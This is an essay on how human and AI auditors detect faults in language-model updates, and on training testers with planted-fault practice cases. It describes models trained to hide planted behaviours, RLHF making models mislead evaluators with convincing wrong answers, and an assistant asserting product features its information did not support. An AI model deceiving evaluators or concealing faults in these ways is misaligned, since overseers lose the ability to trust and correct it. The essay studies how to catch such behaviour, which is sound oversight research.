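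By chatting with the models, the agent could find behaviours that show in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. But when a model deferred to users who were wrong, the agent identified it in only 17 of 64 runs. Flattery and deference are both forms of sycophancy, but a tester could easily detect flattery and miss deference. If she knows her subject and asks sensible questions, she may never say anything wrong for the model to agree with.

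The extra access helped the agent find another planted behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat, and tools for examining the model's internals didn't help. But when the agent had the model write the user's message instead of a reply, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated employees of different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

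The invented users were a trace of the conversations the model had been trained on. Continuing plain text probably worked in a similar way. This method found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but the overall figure implies only about 31% on those trained on conversations. The agents never saw any training data, but they found traces of it by making the model write something other than a reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

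Access to internals helped less consistently. On the easiest group of models, the five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly not to admit their behaviour, the agents did slightly worse with these tools than without them. The tools still helped a lot in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in one run out of 16 by chat, in eight with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, and in 14 with a tool that describes the internal activity in words. Having the model continue plain text did at least as well, succeeding in 15 runs.

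### Seeing the evidence and recognising it

The agents often had the evidence and still missed the behaviour. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue plain text without a helper, they never tried it. The summaries of one model's conversations explicitly described its growing enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. When the agents pushed models towards honesty, the models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted effort on them.

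Better access can give an investigator cues, but the investigator still has to know what they mean, as Simon's account of intuition would suggest. Experienced people might have interpreted the enthusiasm correctly, or they might have been quicker to mistake it for sycophancy because they had seen so much sycophancy before. AuditBench can't show which, since no people took part.

The success rates also don't measure false alarms. The agents knew that every model had something to find, and they succeeded if any one of their ten guesses was right. A tester examining a new release first has to decide whether anything is wrong.

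Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and fairly legible part of a model, whereas a fault that arises naturally may be more spread out. Even among their own models, tools that worked well on some groups were useless or harmful on others, which is a reason for caution about using altered models as practice material.

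### How training for approval can hide errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for giving answers that people approve of. People rate or compare answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. If raters catch wrong answers mainly by noticing contradictions in the argument, training will discourage contradictions. The model can then get higher ratings by being right more often, or by being wrong without contradicting itself. In the second case, it makes as many errors as before, but testers can no longer spot them by looking for contradictions.

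*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after the approval training without knowing which was which.

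| Task | Wrong answers accepted as right before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the models' answers, although the models were barely more accurate, if at all. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the story questions, which is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. On the story questions, evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence, although the pay scheme discouraged them from admitting doubt.

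The evaluators had been relying on cues that the training removed. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, and many contained the kinds of mistakes programmers know to look for. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, and were harder to read. Arguments for wrong answers about the stories became more consistent, and the evidence they invented became more convincing.

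### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the model saw so little of each story that in 86% to 88% of cases it couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models didn't see the story at all. The model therefore had little to gain from being right and could earn more reward only by sounding convincing.

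The critics repaired the set-up with the general reward model, using a newer language model that can read longer texts. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the cuts back, the newer model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. The programming task had milder problems of the same sort. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

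Wen's team replied that cutting long texts is common practice. They had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the critique makes it doubtful that ordinary training would produce a model that misleads them so often. It also suggests that the danger is greatest where whoever approves an answer can't check it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, shows that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory.

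### A "yes" that stopped meaning yes

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar effect with a shopping assistant. Simulated customers rated the assistant immediately after talking to it, and the researchers trained it on those ratings. Satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell, eventually below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what such assistants told customers who wanted a particular feature. The assistant's information showed that the product had the feature in a third of cases, showed that it lacked the feature in another third, and included nothing about the feature in the remaining third.

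| What the assistant's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

We can calculate from these figures that 73% of the assistant's positive claims had support in its information before training. Afterwards only 39% did, hardly more than the 33% a customer could expect without asking. A tester who had learned to trust the early version's claims would be wrong most of the time if she took the later version's claims as confirmed.

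The researchers also gave the assistant multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to each option. They concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting what its own probabilities indicated, rather than simply becoming confused about the products. Someone with access to those probabilities could therefore have a cue that was no longer available in the conversation.

Access of this kind doesn't always help, though. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately altered to write flawed code, but it was not much better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

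*RLHS* addressed the problem by letting the simulated customers see how the purchase turned out before they rated the assistant. Satisfaction and real value then rose together. The assistant trained this way also did better in a study with human participants. Both shopping papers come from largely the same team and use the same approval-trained models, so they don't confirm each other independently. Still, the result fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition, since ratings became a better guide once they reflected outcomes instead of first impressions.

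### More confidence, no more accuracy

None of these studies compares experienced testers with novices. Wen's team names this as a limitation, and the investigators in AuditBench were AI systems. Any claim about how years of work with such models affect a tester's judgement therefore rests on reasoning rather than evidence from these studies.

A tester could use one of Kane's faulty models every day for a year without ever writing a prompt that sets off the fault. Her thousand clean conversations would be no better evidence that the model is sound than her first ten, because she would have had the same ones with the model's fault-free twin. Her confidence would probably grow anyway because the conversations all agree, whereas a novice would at least know that she had seen very little.

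Errors that pass a tester's checks can mislead her further. Suppose a model gets 50 programs out of 100 right both before and after approval training, and she accepts all the correct ones. At the rates Wen's team measured, she would also accept about 15 wrong programs before the training and 24 after it. She would count 65 correct programs before and 74 after, and wrongly conclude that the model had improved. Unless she discovers the errors, she also remembers the extra wrong programs as examples of good code, so she is practising in what Hogarth calls a wicked environment.

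She could discover the mistake if someone ran fuller tests and told her the results. The programming problems in Wen's study came with an average of 34 tests each, while evaluators in a pilot had written between two and three per program. After seeing enough results from the fuller tests, she would learn that passing her own few tests was weaker evidence of a correct program than it used to be.

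## Giving testers practice cases with known answers

Like testers, airport security officers and radiologists who read mammograms look for something rare, and when they miss it they may find out years later or never. Both professions now practise on cases with known answers. A developer could create such cases more easily than a hospital can, because it can train a fault into a model, while the hospital has to collect scans of real cancers.

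### False threats in real luggage

Real bombs in luggage are so rare that airport security officers learn almost nothing from their daily work about how well they would spot one. Many airports therefore use software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this method, called threat image projection. An officer who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fictitious. The airport also records the share of fictitious threats that each officer finds, which averaged 88% at the airport in the study. Under European rules, officers who fall below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

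There is some evidence that this makes officers better at the job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that didn't. Officers also found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a system early may differ from the rest in other ways, and outsiders can't check the results because the performance data are secret.

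Collecting scores also doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from them. GAO (2016), the US government's audit office, found that in every year it examined, American airports had failed to send complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration therefore couldn't make full use of the results to improve training. A developer would have the same problem if its teams each kept their own notes on testers' verdicts.

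### Known cancers for mammogram readers

According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer. A mammogram reader who misses a cancer gets no sign of it that day. Screening programmes audit their readers, but collecting enough data on one reader takes several years, according to *Look how far we have come*, a review of reader training.

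Test sets supply the answers sooner. Britain introduced a scheme called PERFORMS in 1991, and all its breast-screening readers must now read 60 test cases twice a year. Australia has a similar scheme called BREAST. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* that a typical BREAST set has 60 cases, about 20 of them with confirmed cancer, and that readers get their results case by case as soon as they finish. At the detection rate in that study, the median reader would find about 21 cancers in a year of ordinary work, so a single set contains nearly a year's worth.

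Scores on such sets reflect performance at work to some extent. *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) compared British readers' PERFORMS scores with their screening records. Readers whom the scheme had identified as outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, about 9% fewer than the 7.9 found by the others. This difference matters to patients but would be very hard to notice from one reader's daily work.

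We can be less certain that the practice improves anyone. Qenam and colleagues compared the detection rates of 41 Australian readers in the two years before their first test set and the two years after it. The median rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 cases, but this could be chance (p = 0.06). Twenty-eight readers improved and 13 got worse. Those who improved had a lower median rate before the test set (52.7) than those who got worse (61.8), which we'd also expect if luck had caused much of the change. A reader with the median workload finds about 42 cancers in two years, and chance alone typically changes that count by six or seven, or about 8.5 per 10,000 cases.

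The study had no control group. Earlier work by the same team compared participants with readers who had never taken a test set, and only the participants improved. But that comparison wasn't randomized, and keener readers may be more likely to take a test. One member of the team sits on the board of a company that provides medical imaging education.

Test sets can also target false alarms. A growing number of women without cancer were being recalled for further examination in British breast screening, so in 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases with features that don't need a recall. An abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) reports on 317 readers who took ordinary sets before and after the optional one. Their recall rate fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, and the share of cases they correctly returned to routine screening rose from 83.3% to 88.0%. Both measurements come from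 test sets, and the later set may have been easier. The evidence from mammography therefore gives developers more reason to use practice cases to measure testers than to expect the cases to improve them.

### Missing what is rare

Practice sets contain far more of what people are looking for than real work does. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed this effect in expert mammogram readers. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. They missed a much smaller share of the same cancers than the screening service had.

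Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to remove the effect, including making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at, and filming them as they search. So telling a tester to take her time probably won't help much.

Adding known targets did help in the researchers' own experiments. Students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each extra one, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students weren't simply reporting a T everywhere.

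The benefit didn't extend to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, which may explain why the benefit was limited to that letter.

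A fourth experiment tested whether people needed the feedback. Students without it still found more of the letter that the extra displays mostly contained, apparently because they had come to expect it. Students with feedback found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but their improvement from the extra displays wasn't significantly larger. In the first experiment, the extra displays had raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, so some of the benefit may last only while the extra displays continue.

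Searching for a letter is much simpler than judging a conversation, and nobody has shown that these results hold for testers. But they give a developer two reasons for caution. A tester who has just practised on a set of models, half of them faulty, may be more alert than she is during normal work, so her practice score may overstate how many faults she usually finds. And if she practises mostly on spotting flattery, she may not get better at noticing when a model invents sources.

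### How the nurses' intuition became a course

Practice cases show how often a person is right but not which cues she is using. Naturalistic decision researchers have a method for identifying those cues. Their best-known example is the neonatal nurses who sensed infections before blood tests detected them.

Kahneman and Klein describe how Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied these nurses, who at first couldn't say how they recognised a sick baby. The researchers used cognitive task analysis, questioning the nurses in detail about particular incidents, and identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on experience with adult patients would have misread them.

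Crandall and another colleague confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital, then wrote a widely used course to teach the cues to newcomers. Checking them at a second hospital was important because people often give sincere but wrong reasons for their judgements. The course's popularity doesn't show how much earlier its students detected infections, but the interviews turned a feeling that only experienced nurses had into cues that others could check and learn.

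### From "slightly off" to something countable

A developer could use the same method when a tester says that a model feels off. Asking her why invites a theory, and in spring 2025 she would probably have repeated whatever explanation her colleagues were giving. The interviewer should instead ask her to open the conversation that first made her uneasy and find where the feeling began. He can then ask what she had expected the model to write there, what last month's version would have written, whether anything similar happened in another conversation, and whether there was one that seemed fine. He shouldn't suggest words such as "sycophantic", because she may adopt them.

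Suppose the tester points to an answer about leaving a job to open a shop. She had expected the model to ask about savings, but it first praised her courage. It does the same in a second conversation. The cue may be that the new version praises a plan before asking questions or raising objections.

A colleague can then check the tester's impression without relying on her memory. He gives 200 requests for advice to both versions, hides which version wrote which answer, and counts the answers that begin with praise. If he finds 40 from the old version and 70 from the new one, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times. The tester has identified a real change, and the developer can decide whether it matters. If the counts are about equal, she learns that opening praise wasn't what had changed.

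Something may have been wrong even if nobody can find the cue a tester noticed. Russell's expert readers recognised disguised articles, but their own guidebook didn't help a model detect them. A tester may also be responding to a combination of features, none of which has changed much alone. If interviews don't reveal the cue, the developer can still give the tester unlabelled conversations from both versions and ask her to sort them, to find out whether she perceives a difference.

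### A practice scheme for testers

Interviews depend on a tester having noticed something. To find out how often testers notice faults, a developer needs altered versions of its current model, each with one known fault, along with unaltered versions. It could create some faults by further training and others with hidden instructions. People without access to a developer's models could start with the 56 altered models that Sheshadri and colleagues have released, though these are based on an older open model.

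The tester gets the versions one at a time, in random order and under meaningless names. Nobody tells her how many are faulty. She talks to each for as long as she would in an ordinary vibe check, then writes a separate verdict on each possible fault, such as flattery, invented facts, false claims about what the model has done, ignored instructions, and coldness. For each verdict, she gives a percentage probability that the fault is present and marks the passages she based it on.

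Having testers mark the faulty passage helps catch those who are right for the wrong reason. Mammogram schemes measure separately whether readers recognise that a case has cancer and whether they point to the right spot. Among the Australian readers who later improved, the median was 92.5% for recognising a cancer case and 79% for locating the cancer. Among the others, it was 85% and 61%. Similarly, a tester who flags a flattering version because she dislikes its bullet points would get credit for the flag but not for finding the fault.

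A tester should get the answer the same day, while she still remembers the conversation, and it should include passages that show the fault. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* describes training in which readers saw their own marks beside the true location of each cancer. The Czech experiment suggests that being told only "right" or "wrong" can help when the cues are strong, but a tester who missed a fault needs to see what she missed.

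If testers answer in percentages, the developer can score their confidence as well as their accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the fault is there and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% scores 0.04 when the fault is there and 0.64 when it isn't, while always answering 50% gives 0.25. On average, a tester gets the best score by stating the probability she believes, so she has no reason to exaggerate her confidence.

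At two versions a day, a tester could judge 20 altered and 20 unaltered versions in four working weeks, whereas by the earlier calculation she would need 36 years to see 18 bad updates. But a good total score can hide a kind of fault that she always misses. If the 20 altered versions contain five kinds of fault, four of each, she could find 16 and still miss every fault of one kind. Testing her on 20 cases of each kind would take 100 altered versions, so a developer might begin with the faults that worry it most.

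Developers need to update the practice cases with each generation of models. Cases from o1-pro would have shown Annotator 3 within a few sessions that a trusted cue failed on that model. If a developer also kept some cases from older models, it could distinguish a tester who has had a bad month from one whose cues are out of date, since the tester with outdated cues would still do well on the older models.

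To measure the effect of rarity, the developer should mix some known cases into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did. This is easiest with single answers, because testers read thousands of them. Testing whole versions takes much longer. If only one in ten is faulty, a tester needs 200 sessions to see 20 faulty versions. The developer might still keep adding known faults indefinitely, because it can produce as many as it likes, unlike a hospital, and testers who see faults regularly may stay more alert to them.

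Two exercises have already scored people against a known answer: one in which four teams searched for a model's hidden aim, and one that the UK AI Security Institute ran with five models. They produced too few verdicts to measure any individual's skill, and neither was meant as regular practice.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a tester flags 16 of the 20 altered versions and 6 of the 20 unaltered ones. Her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 30%. Someone who flagged the same number of versions at random would do at least this well in fewer than 1 in 500 attempts, so she is almost certainly noticing something.

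When she flags a real update, she is still more likely to be wrong than right. If one update in ten is bad, 100 updates would turn out like this.

| | She flags it | She passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad updates | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good updates | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Only 8 of her 35 flags are correct, so a flag raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 23%. The same result comes from a rule that works for any tester:

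odds after a flag = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.3 to 1, or a probability of about 23%.

Whether 23% is high enough to act on depends on how much the action would set the developer back compared with a bad launch. Suppose an investigation sets the developer back a twentieth as much, and always finds a fault if there is one. Then it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 5%, so the developer should investigate her flag. It would be worthwhile even if it found only one fault in four. But if blocking the update sets the developer back half as much as a bad launch, the probability has to exceed 50%, and 23% is far too low to justify it.

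If an investigation costs 1 unit and a bad launch costs 20, the developer should investigate any update with more than a 5% chance of a fault. Without a tester, that means every update, since each has a 10% chance. When the tester passes an update, the chance falls to 3%, so the developer can skip the investigation. Investigating all 100 updates would cost 100 units. Investigating only the 35 she flags costs 35, and the two bad updates she misses cost another 40, for a total of 75, which is a quarter less.

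Twenty cases of each kind give only rough rates, however. The 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from 56% to 94%, and for her false-alarm rate from 12% to 54%. Given these intervals, the probability of a fault after a flag is between about 13% and 37%. That whole range is above 5% and below 50%, so the developer should investigate her flags but shouldn't block an update because of a single flag alone. The probability of a fault after a pass could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. That range includes the 5% threshold, so she would need about 70 cases of each kind before the developer could safely skip investigating when she gives a pass.

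These ranges account for chance but not for the low-prevalence effect. If she became more reluctant to flag anything at work, with 60% hits and 15% false alarms, a case she flagged would have a 31% chance of having a fault, and a case she passed would have a 5% chance. If she missed more faults but raised no fewer false alarms, her flags and passes would both be less informative. Her results on the cases with known answers in her ordinary work would show which had happened.

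Several flags can justify stronger action than one flag, but only if the testers judge independently. If two independent testers with the same rates both flagged the model, the probability would rise to 44%. With three it would rise to 68%, enough to block the launch. Testers who have talked to each other, or who all learned their cues from the same models, tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional flag from them adds less. The developer can measure this from the practice sessions by checking how often the testers raise false alarms on the same unaltered versions.

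### Learning the marks of a planted fault

The main objection is that testers may learn to recognise planted faults by features that natural faults don't have. Airports have this problem too. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 images with added threats. The officers judged that 24% showed visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and 26% showed something no terrorist would do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse. They judged that 34% had at least one of these defects. An officer who found all of those images and 80% of the rest would have a hit rate of 87%, so her airport would overestimate how well she finds real weapons.

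The officers in that study knew that every image contained an added threat, so they may have noticed flaws that they would overlook at work. But a tester spends much longer with a model than an officer does with a bag, which gives her more time to notice such flaws. Further training can make a model repetitive or clumsy in ways unrelated to the planted fault, and she could learn to flag any version that seems tampered with. The feedback she received would then be quick and clear but misleading, and the developer would have created a wicked environment.

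A simple precaution is to give the sound versions similar extra training. If the developer trains the faulty version on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate flattery, it can train the sound one on 3,000 ordinary conversations of similar length. Both will then carry traces of the extra training, and only the fault will distinguish them. After some sessions, somebody should also ask testers to guess how each version was made, because the precaution has failed if they can tell.

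The developer can also plant the same fault in several ways, letting testers practise on faults planted by training and then examining them on faults planted by hidden instructions. This checks whether skill at finding one kind carries over to the other, though AuditBench's uneven results suggest it may not.

Natural faults, which developers introduced by accident, are the best test of testers' intuitions. OpenAI could ask testers to compare the withdrawn GPT-4o update with its predecessor, and Anthropic could recreate the bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning. These well-known cases would work only with testers who don't recognise them, but developers presumably have many candidate versions that they rejected without publicity. A randomised trial could then show whether practice with known answers improves testers' judgment. Half the testers would get answers during practice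 and half wouldn't, and both groups would judge planted and natural faults that they hadn't seen before. If those who got answers did better only on planted faults, the practice would have taught them to recognise faults that developers plant.
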